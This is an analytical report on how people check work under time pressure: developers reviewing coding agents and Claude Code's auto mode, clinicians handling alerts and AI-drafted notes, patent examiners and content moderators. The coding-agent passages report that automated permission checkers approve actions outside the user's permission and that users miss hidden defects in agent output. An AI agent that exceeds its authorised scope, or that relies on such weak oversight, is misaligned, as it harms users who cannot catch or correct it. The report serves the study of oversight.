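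Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the required tests, but in 23 of those cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In 35 cases the participant produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognize what it showed.

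Most people who missed a defect did not know it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failed cases. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of that time must have gone into the repair.

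So relieving the developer of other work would not be enough if she didn't know what to test. But the exercises were short, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes felt low. The results also varied greatly with the defect, from 8% fixed in one task to 75% in another.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it fits the account of the interviewee who stopped checking once the agent seemed reliable.

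### Does an automated check remove the duty?

In auto mode, developers no longer have to answer most prompts for routine commands. By Anthropic's figures, they lose little protection, because testers caught so few dangerous commands. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed on his weblog that asking people to keep clicking "OK" will not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

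Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. These prompts should be easier to take seriously because they are rare and more likely to deserve refusal. But the developer may have spent the past two hours on something else, and has to work out what the agent was doing before she can answer.

She also has to set limits in advance. This is a burden because a request such as "delete the old test files" rarely says whose files the agent may delete. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that automated checkers in three coding agents approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the user's permission when requests left such limits unstated, and far fewer when requests spelled them out.

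People may not want to decide in advance. In Yan's experiment, people in a third group each set four standing rules, for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Overall, this group stopped about 40% of unrequested actions, a smaller share than either of the other groups. Yan recruited part of the group later, without random assignment, but their choices still show that rules meant to replace prompts can easily bring the prompts back.

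As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving an agent's actions towards watching it work. The Decoder, a news site, reported Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting takes fewer clicks than approving each action, but it depends on the user noticing a problem without a prompt.

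Auto mode moves much of the checking to the end of the job. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests to review in the morning. He can read them in one sitting, without an agent waiting for his answer every few seconds. That should help if divided attention was the problem, but it will not help if he has his own features to deliver that day. Colleagues who review the code face the same pressure. According to Anthropic, customers on its company plans who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests.

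Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for the most sensitive work, although the testers in its own experiment did badly. Those testers were answering a stream of mostly harmless prompts while doing something else. An engineer who switches to manual approval for ten minutes because he is about to change a live system knows why he is reading each command. Neither the experiment nor the flagged sessions measured how many mistakes he would catch.

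## How do clinicians handle computer alerts and AI drafts?

Doctors were responding to software prompts in the middle of other work long before developers were. When a doctor orders a drug through a hospital's electronic record system, software called *clinical decision support* checks the order against details such as the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function. If it finds a possible problem, it usually opens a warning over the order, and the doctor has to respond before going on. The software also produces reminders, such as when a patient is due for a flu vaccine.

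When a doctor prescribes a drug, software checks the order and alerts her if it may be wrong. She then decides whether to act on the warning or dismiss it and proceed, which is called an *alert override*. This reverses the roles in the permission prompt, where a coding agent proposes an action and a developer has to check it. The doctor's primary job is treating the patient, so answering alerts is a side duty. It is easier than the developer's in one way, because the software has already picked out the order that may be wrong.

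### When is an override a mistake?

Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of medication warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) reports that prescribers observed on three cardiology wards in an English hospital overrode a similar share, 69% of 199 alerts.

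The researchers judged about 60% of the overrides at the teaching hospital appropriate, but the share varied greatly between types of alert.

| Reason for the alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Hospital prefers a different drug | 82.5% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% |
| Patient's kidney function | 2.2% |

Nearly all the clinicians who dismissed a duplicate-drug warning were right to do so, but nearly all who dismissed a kidney warning were wrong, so an override rate doesn't measure how often clinicians make mistakes.

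The two overall figures give a rough upper limit on the catch rate. Of 1,000 alerts, clinicians would have accepted 267 and overridden 733, about 293 of them wrongly. If every acceptance was correct, they acted on 267 of the roughly 560 alerts that deserved it, or 48%. The true figure could be a little higher or much lower, because the two percentages may not cover exactly the same alerts and some acceptances were probably unnecessary.

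*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, the group most likely to be careless. Even so, 68.2% of these 496 overrides were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Clinicians in these practices accepted 40% of alerts overall, perhaps because the system left out many unimportant warnings.

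Override rates also depend on what researchers count. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 studies of medication alerts. Some studies counted only the button the doctor clicked in the warning. Others also checked the patient's record for a later change, since a doctor may dismiss a warning and then lower the dose. In the three studies that reported both counts, acceptance was on average about twice as high by the broader count, and in one it was 47% instead of 18%. The broader count can overstate acceptance, because some of those doctors would have lowered the dose anyway.

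A doctor's promise to monitor a patient is less reliable than a change to the order. Some systems let doctors override a warning by making such a promise. According to Hussain and colleagues, the Harvard researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had promised it. A promise takes one click, and the patient's next doctor is unlikely to look it up.

### Do busier clinicians ignore more alerts?

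If overwork causes clinicians to override alerts, those with more work should accept fewer of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested this using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. The records ran from January 2010 to June 2013 and contained about 430,000 visits, 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

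They compared two explanations of *alert fatigue*. Under *cognitive overload*, clinicians receive more information than they have the time or concentration to sort through, so they would accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated work or a greater number of uninformative alerts. Under *desensitisation*, clinicians stop responding to an alert after seeing it often, so they would accept a new alert often at first and less over time. A clinic with an overload problem should remove useless alerts or lighten the work, while one with a desensitisation problem should retire old alerts or change how they look.

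The table shows the share of reminders accepted by clinicians above and below the median on each measure. The last column gives the effect after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

| Measure | Above median | Below median | Adjusted effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% | None detected |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% | 30% lower for each extra reminder |
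| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% | 10% lower for each extra 5 percentage points |
| Number of illnesses per patient | 18.9% | 23.5% | Lower, but narrowly short of significance |
| Drug alerts per visit | 22.7% | 19.8% | 91% higher for each extra alert |

Workload made no detectable difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders, but acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. Suppose a doctor accepts 20% of reminders when she gets three per visit. If the added reminders caused the drop, she would accept 14% when she gets four and about 10% when she gets five. The average number she acts on per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 and then to 0.49, even though she received more reminders.

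This finding counts against the idea that people with more work in total check less, but it doesn't rule out that busyness causes poor checking. Visits per year is a poor measure of hurry. The median was 1,357, or about six per working day, which suggests that many of these clinicians worked part time or had other duties. A doctor who sees six patients a day all year has almost the same yearly total as one who sees 24 a day on only 57 days. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking, and they compared different clinicians rather than the same clinician on quiet and hectic days.

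The number of reminders per visit is closer to a measure of time per item. If a doctor can spare two minutes of a visit for reminders, three reminders get 40 seconds each and six get 20. Read this way, the result supports the third explanation for poor checking, too little time per item. But the extra reminders may have been less useful, or a patient who came in with chest pain may have had no interest in a cholesterol test. The researchers could not judge whether each override was appropriate, so they could not distinguish doctors who had stopped reading the reminders from those who were setting sensible priorities.

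In the last row of the table, clinicians who got more drug alerts accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload would produce. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they take, explains this. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so no factor could have reduced that rate much further.

A study by Miller and colleagues, cited by Ancker and colleagues, provides better evidence for overload because it counted actual mistakes. Experts read patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts, and the only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. However, an influential review by van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

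Repeats made up about a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders and almost a third of her drug alerts. When a clinician overrode a reminder for a patient, she overrode later repeats of it 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when she had first accepted it. This may be habit, but it may also be consistent judgement, because a patient who refuses a vaccine in October will often refuse it in November.

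Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation. Only one of six new reminders showed an early peak followed by a decline, and it was for flu vaccination, which many patients had probably had elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier trial by Embi and Leonard, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Monthly averages would also hide fatigue that builds up during a day and disappears overnight. Ancker's finding and Anthropic's could therefore both be right, since Anthropic's testers became worse at stopping dangerous commands within a single session.

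### How long do clinicians look at an alert?

Clinicians close most pop-up alerts quickly. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) timed 1.2 million of them at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. The study left out drug-interaction and duplicate-drug warnings because the system could not time them.

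In three seconds, a clinician can recognise a familiar message but can't weigh up a new one. Alerts about patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, against 2.6 for the others, which suggests that clinicians noticed what they were closing at least some of the time. But safety alerts were also rarer and more likely to require typing or a change to the order, which could also explain the difference. For one new alert, about uncontrolled blood pressure, the median time fell from ten seconds to six by the third month. The doctors may have learned to read it faster or stopped reading part of it.

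Alerts took up little time in total. The median clinician spent 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts and 28 seconds on outpatient ones, so for most, spending twice as long on each alert would have added only a minute or so a month. Even the busiest 5%, who saw an average of 169 alerts a month, spent only 13 minutes on them. The Duke researchers concluded that the interruption probably bothers clinicians more than the lost time does. This suggests that the problem is divided attention, or weak incentives, since the doctor gains little from reading an alert about billing. Time may still be short when the alert appears, because a patient is talking and the next one is waiting.

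The median clinician at Duke saw 12 of these alerts a month. The typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year, or over 400 a month combined. People use the term "alert fatigue" for both situations and seldom define it.

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined how 22 systematic reviews of alerts measured alert fatigue. Only one review defined fatigue precisely enough to show whether it was present, and that review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which would distinguish clinicians fatigued by alerts from those who never found them useful.

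They also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. Clinicians who are too tired to read alerts should override every type at about the same rate. If they override some types much more than others, they are probably telling the types apart, and their mistakes may come from misjudging a particular warning. At the 793-bed hospital, override rates differed between types. General fatigue is therefore a poor explanation for the dismissed kidney warnings, and stating the danger more clearly might have helped more than cutting the number of alerts overall.

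In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, junior doctors reported missing some alerts, skimming others and struggling to understand still others. Some had seen patients miss doses or receive drugs they were allergic to. These are recollections, so they cannot show how often alert fatigue caused such errors.

### Sending alerts to pharmacists

Hussain and colleagues compared the most common ways hospitals have redesigned alerts: colour-coding warnings by danger, adding a button for the usual correction, and making the doctor give a reason for an override. None of these clearly led prescribers to accept more advice. Only fitting alerts to people's roles appeared to help, which in practice meant sending some of them to pharmacists, who then advised the doctor.

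The evidence is thin. Only 22 of the studies measured acceptance in the broader way, by looking for changes to the prescription. Average acceptance was 39% in the 15 studies where pop-ups interrupted the prescriber and 62% in the other seven. Of those seven, four sent the alerts to pharmacists, two used post or fax, and one had doctors start the check themselves. Hussain and colleagues singled out the pharmacists from a graph of the results, without a separate statistical test.

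The subject of the alerts may explain part of the difference. The pharmacists' alerts covered tasks such as choosing antibiotics and adjusting doses for weak kidneys. Clinicians at the teaching hospital were almost always wrong to override kidney warnings in particular, so those warnings may deserve a higher acceptance rate whoever receives them.

There are still good reasons to expect the arrangement to work. Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists deliver warnings more politely than a pop-up in red capitals, filter out irrelevant ones, and free the doctor to think about the patient. Incentives probably help too. Checking medicines is part of a pharmacist's main job, so she has less reason to hurry through an alert. A doctor also knows that the pharmacist will notice if he ignores her phone call, whereas nobody may ever look at a dismissed pop-up.

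After adjustment, nurse practitioners in Ancker and colleagues' study were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, though both groups accepted very few (0.9% and 0.2%). Nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or their shorter training in pharmacology may make the advice more useful to them.

A hospital could also try to make doctors comply with an alert by using a *hard stop*, which is very difficult or impossible to override. But patients depend on doctors being able to overrule the machine when it is wrong. According to Hussain and colleagues, hard stops have sometimes prevented patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time.

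### Signing off AI-written notes

An *AI scribe* listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. She has to find the mistakes in the draft herself, much as the developer does with her coding agent, whereas a prescribing alert shows her which order to look at. She adopts the scribe to save time, so each minute she spends checking reduces the benefit.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and things said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft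 included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes.

If the rated notes were typical, the 7,545 drafts contained about 400 such errors, or 13 per physician in two months. The true number could be higher, because the physicians could only report errors they noticed. Today's scribes may make fewer mistakes than those of 2024.

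Taylor and colleagues could not say how many errors survived into the signed notes, but they had the vendor's figures on editing for 960 notes. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and physicians left 14.9% of notes exactly as the AI had written them. Physicians may still have read these unedited notes carefully, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated.

Heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking either. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, presumably to adjust the style, since they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. A doctor can rewrite a third of a note and leave the wrong dose in it, so counting edits has the same weakness as counting comments on a pull request.

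The pilot also provides a small example of a side duty left unfinished. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but the median physician rated 11, even though the form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. The physicians were volunteers who were interested in the technology, and they received regular reminders.

Serious mistakes are also rare. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and considered 44% of those cases significant, or about one sentence in 155. As in the visual search experiments, a busy doctor may overlook errors this rare, especially in text that reads smoothly.

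Omissions are more common than inventions, and nothing on the page reveals them. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues in which 25 of 100 AI-written clinical summaries left something out and two contained inventions. The doctor has a big advantage over a separate reviewer because she was in the room and may remember what the patient said. She is less likely to remember if she leaves the notes until the evening, after seeing 20 other patients.

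Careful checking can work. *For the record*, a review of documentation tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. A clinic that counts on the AI scribe to make room for extra appointments may be filling time that its doctors need for editing.

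Some clinicians admit that they don't fully check AI drafts. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 professionals at a large Romanian hospital. Of these, 56 used generative AI at least weekly for documents such as referral letters and discharge summaries, mostly through ChatGPT. They reported checking an average of 70% of the AI's output line by line before it went into the record. Nearly two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

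Respondents who trusted the AI more checked a smaller share of its output. The correlation was modest (−0.31), and a single survey cannot show whether trust reduces checking or people who check less find fewer reasons for distrust. Respondents estimated how much they checked, so the real share of checked documents may be below 70%.

Other evidence suggests that doctors don't simply copy what AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors may have weighed the AI's assessments carefully or paid them little attention, since the notes would look similar in both cases.

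### Replying to patients

Doctors seem to edit AI-drafted messages to patients more often than AI-written notes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

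One possible reason is that the patient reads the message and may write back if it makes no sense, whereas a mistake in a note can go unnoticed for years. This would fit the finding that people take more care over work that others can see. But the drafts may also have needed more editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the AI's drafts often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work.

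An obviously unsuitable draft is annoying but fairly safe, because the doctor has to engage with it. As drafts improve, she will need to change fewer of them, so it will become harder to tell from her edits whether she is still reading them.

### Judging images against the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of time pressure on pathologists' judgements. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first worked without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real system, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

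Laboratories need to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells for genetic testing, so the researchers used a threshold of 25% to decide whether a judgement was right. They counted a case as automation bias if the expert's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold without AI and moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
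|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown made experts rely slightly more on the AI, but it did not make automation bias more frequent. When experts did make a mistake by following the AI, their estimates were further off under the countdown. That difference could easily be chance, since it rests on 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

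Relying on the AI under time pressure was also reasonable. The experts' unaided estimates got worse when they had to hurry, and combining two imperfect estimates usually reduces the error. The AI lowered the average error in both conditions. But a hospital that looked only at average error would have missed that the AI did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, where its advice overturned 38 correct judgements and corrected 29 wrong ones.

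The 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560 judgements) understates how often experts made this mistake when it was possible. The 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so automation bias could not have occurred.

The experiment is useful for studying side duties mainly because the experts had no other work to do and no bonus for speed. Without those pressures, a shortage of time did only modest harm. However, ten seconds may be almost enough for a task that pathologists normally do by quick visual estimate, and the researchers point out that the pressure in a real laboratory comes from a backlog of cases rather than a clock. Hurrying can do much more harm when a radiologist has to search a whole CT scan.

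Radiologists who tested the system described in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) could copy and edit its draft reports, and their average reported time for reading a CT scan and writing it up fell from 26 minutes to 13. They said they had missed no findings in their own reading, but the researchers did not test their accuracy. The AI may have mainly saved typing, so that the radiologists looked at the images as carefully as before, or it may have shortened their search, in which case they may have missed things without knowing it.

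*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which readers judged preliminary chest X-ray reports written by AI or by radiologists. They accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists', and found missed abnormalities in about 18% of each. The AI did nearly as well as the radiologists, but a doctor who signed every AI draft without reading it would still pass on many errors.

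Reading reports closely takes time that senior radiologists may not have. According to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, those in major Chinese hospitals review over 100 reports a day on average. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, the fastest radiologist took three hours to check 100 reports for errors, and the slowest took more than five. If AI drafts let their colleagues write twice as many reports, senior radiologists working at that pace would need between six and eleven hours a day to check them.

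## What happens when full-time reviewers work to quotas?

Full-time reviewers have no other job competing for their time, but many work to quotas. US patent examiners are the best-studied case. They decide whether inventions deserve patents, and their quotas change at known points in their careers.

A patent application describes an invention and sets out *claims*, which define what the applicant wants exclusive rights to. The examiner searches the *prior art* (earlier patents and other publications) to see whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. A single earlier document that covers the whole invention shows that it isn't new. Showing that it was obvious takes longer, because she usually has to find several documents that each cover part of it and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. The law presumes that an application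 is valid, so she has to grant the patent unless she can state a reason for rejecting it.

The US Patent and Trademark Office gives examiners up to two credits per application for completing certain steps, and expects a set number of credits every two weeks. In effect, this gives each examiner a certain number of hours per application, depending on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by 10% to 15%.

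| Pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

These hours are averages, so an examiner who spends an extra day on a difficult application has to save a day elsewhere.

### Following the same examiner as her hours shrink

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions as a natural experiment. They matched the records of 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, with the pay grades of about 9,000 examiners. They then compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, which removes the effect of any lasting differences in strictness between examiners.

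Supervisors assign applications within a technical group roughly at random, so a newly promoted examiner should get much the same mix of applications as before. The rules for earning bonuses and credits also stay the same. The table shows how decisions changed between GS-7 and GS-14, as the hours fell by about half.

| Measure | Average | Change, in percentage points | Change after accounting for years of experience |
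|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Obviousness as a share of rejections | 45.4% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Share of cited prior art that came from the examiner | 54.6% | −5.1 | −2.0 |
| US patents that Europe and Japan also allowed | 44.2% | – | −7.0 |

Examiners granted more patents at every step up the scale and did less of the time-consuming work. Rejections for obviousness became less common, while other kinds of rejection levelled off. The measure of how much examiners searched is crude, because it covers only granted patents and depends on how much prior art the applicant supplied.

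The last row of the table is evidence that the higher grant rate reflects mistakes rather than a correction for having been too strict before. The European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application, were less likely to allow the inventions that higher-grade US examiners had approved.

A rough calculation suggests that the additional patents were poor. Suppose an examiner grants 58 of every 100 applications at GS-7 and 68 at GS-14, while the share of her grants that both foreign offices also allow falls from 48% to 41%. About 28 of her patents would pass abroad at either grade, so hardly any of the extra ten would. This is only an indication, because the foreign offices also make mistakes and only some inventors apply to all three offices.

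Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner gets, the office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. That figure is based on the larger of the two estimates in the table. Using the smaller one would roughly halve it.

### Are senior examiners simply faster?

The Patent Office gives senior examiners less time because it expects them to need less. An examiner who has read hundreds of applications for hand tools should recognise an old idea sooner than a newcomer.

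Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, had already found that more experienced examiners cited less prior art, granted more patents, and more often granted them without a single rejection. But they studied 10,000 applications filed in one month and had no data on promotions, so they could not separate the effect of experience from the effect of having fewer hours.

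Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of experience from that of promotion because examiners spend different lengths of time at each of the higher grades. Grant rates tended to fall between promotions, when they should have risen if experience alone made examiners grant more. When examiners reached GS-14, their grant rate jumped to about 8 percentage points above its level early in GS-12. By their ninth year at GS-14, it had dropped by more than 5 points. Rejections for obviousness, in contrast, rose with time in a grade and fell at promotion. So examiners probably do get better with practice, but each promotion seems to take away more time than practice has saved them. The evidence is strongest for GS-14 and for examiners who rise slowly, because relatively few stay long at GS-12 or GS-13.

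Promotion also changes supervision. Near the top of the scale, examiners gain the authority to sign off decisions without a senior colleague's review, so they might grant more because nobody is checking. That cannot explain the rises at lower grades, where formal supervision stays the same, although supervisors may relax informally. Frakes and Wasserman add that shirking examiners would have no special reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. This argument is weaker, because people avoiding effort would probably drop the most laborious kind of rejection first.

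The most serious challenge comes from a study of how senior examiners use their experience. It appears in Wilson-deGrazia (2019), *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, a thesis written largely while its author worked at the Patent Office, and later as deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu (2021), *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes*. The thesis argues that many quick approvals result from negotiation. An examiner who finds an invention patentable but its claim too broad can contact the applicant, agree on new wording and allow the application in the first round. She gets both credits at once, and the applicant's remaining wait is less than half as long as after a formal rejection.

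Once the researchers accounted for these *examiner's amendments*, first-round approvals rose only at GS-14, and by less than earlier work had suggested. They also found no significant difference in quality between applications amended by examiners and approved in the first round and those approved after one rejection. The median amendment did not change the length of the shortest main claim, though changing a single word can alter what a patent covers.

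Some of the senior examiners' speed is therefore skill. But the finding explains less about the overall grant rate, because an application that an examiner amends and approves in the first round might have succeeded in the second anyway. It also doesn't fully account for the results at GS-14, where examiners have the fewest hours per application and decide about 35% of all applications, and it doesn't explain why patents granted after promotions did worse abroad.

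### Drug patents and the day of promotion

Frakes and Wasserman's later study of drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), had data on the exact day of each promotion. It separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from *secondary* patents, which cover features such as the dose or a slow-release form. Examiners can search for a chemical structure easily, and the rules for judging one are fairly clear, so they should still handle active ingredients well when time is short. It is harder to decide whether a slow-release version of a known drug would have been obvious.

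The measure of a US patent's quality was again its success in Europe. For secondary patents, the success rate was 9.7 percentage points lower in the year after an examiner's promotion than in the year before, against an average of 86%. For active-ingredient patents, it was only 2.3 points lower, which could be chance, though the comparison included just 162 of them. The promoted examiners' results had been steady beforehand, which is evidence against the office having promoted people whose standards were already slipping.

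The drop lasted for several quarters and had largely disappeared by the end of the year. Examiners apparently adapted to the shorter time, though perhaps not completely. If they had never recovered from any of the three promotions between GS-11 and GS-14, the gap between those grades would be about 29 points, but Frakes and Wasserman found about 10. An employer who tightens a quota may therefore see the worst of the damage in the first months.

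Two further results support lack of time as the cause. In February 2010 the office gave examiners at every grade two more hours per application, and the European success rate of secondary patents rose without anyone changing rank. Promotion also did less harm when the European office had handled the same application first and its search report might therefore have been available to the US examiner.

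### Is the problem time or motivation?

The effects of time and incentives are still hard to separate here, because the hours are only a target. A GS-14 examiner can spend 20 hours on an application for a hand tool, but she will fall behind on credits, and the office considers workload when it promotes people. A promotion tightens the throughput target, and the examiner decides where to save the time. In the multitask model's terms, she neglects the work that credits do not measure.

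*Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, from the University of Akron, describes a model which implies that patent screening works relatively well, largely because examiners are well motivated. If that is right, even people who care about the work let more through when the quota tightens.

Rewarding speed does not always have this effect. In 2011 the office added bonuses tied to daily measures of how long applications had been pending. In *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, Frakes and Wasserman (2024) found that examiners stopped bunching their work around the two-weekly deadlines and that applications moved through much faster, with no matching loss of accuracy. The bonuses encouraged examiners to do the work sooner, but the office did not change the hours allotted to each application. A company that wants quicker reviews could likewise start by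 reducing how long items wait, rather than how long reviewers spend reading them.

The office also has a financial reason to tolerate too many grants. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) report in *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* that examining an application cost the office about $4,200 in 2016, but a large company paid only $1,600 for the examination. The office makes up much of the difference from fees it collects only on granted patents, and in earlier research they found that it granted more when money was short. Managers who see grants rising under a tight quota therefore have little financial reason to loosen it, though this can't explain why one examiner's grant rate jumps when she is promoted.

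### Moderators with 19 seconds per post

Content moderators have only seconds for each decision, compared with hours for patent examiners. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes research by Tania Chatterjee, who interviewed social media moderators in India and watched them work by screen-share. They routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each without breaks. In that time they had to apply long guidelines, often to posts from other continents.

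Unlike patent examiners, these moderators had some choice about what to review first. They took the items they could judge quickly and left the complicated ones unreviewed, so a harmful post that needed thought could stay online.

The number of clicks also affected moderators' decisions. On some platforms, moderators could remove a post in two steps but needed four to *de-rank* it, which leaves it online but shows it to fewer people, and they were more likely to remove such posts altogether. If the two extra steps take four seconds, a moderator who de-ranks 300 posts in a shift loses 20 minutes, enough time to review about 60 others.

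Moderators also relied on automated tools that removed flagged words or phrases, because this was faster than assessing the content themselves. With 19 seconds per item, a moderator could distrust the tool completely and still use it, so this reliance may not have been automation bias. The Indian moderators were also poorly paid and had little training, and with jobs scarce they were unlikely to complain about the targets.

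The Queensland evidence comes from interviews and observation and includes no error rate. It shows convincingly how a quota shapes moderators' choices, but not how many wrong decisions resulted or how many the same moderators would have made with a minute per post.

A 2020 report from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights estimated that Facebook's moderators made about 300,000 mistakes a day. The estimate assumed that they reviewed three million items a day and got one in ten wrong, a rate based on a 2018 statement by the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It does not show how many of the mistakes were due to haste.

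### What does an accuracy score measure?

Moderators are supposed to be accurate as well as fast. An employer can check their accuracy by having an auditor make a fresh decision on a sample of the posts each moderator reviewed, and scoring the moderator by how often the two agree. This treats the auditor's decision as correct, although auditors make mistakes too.

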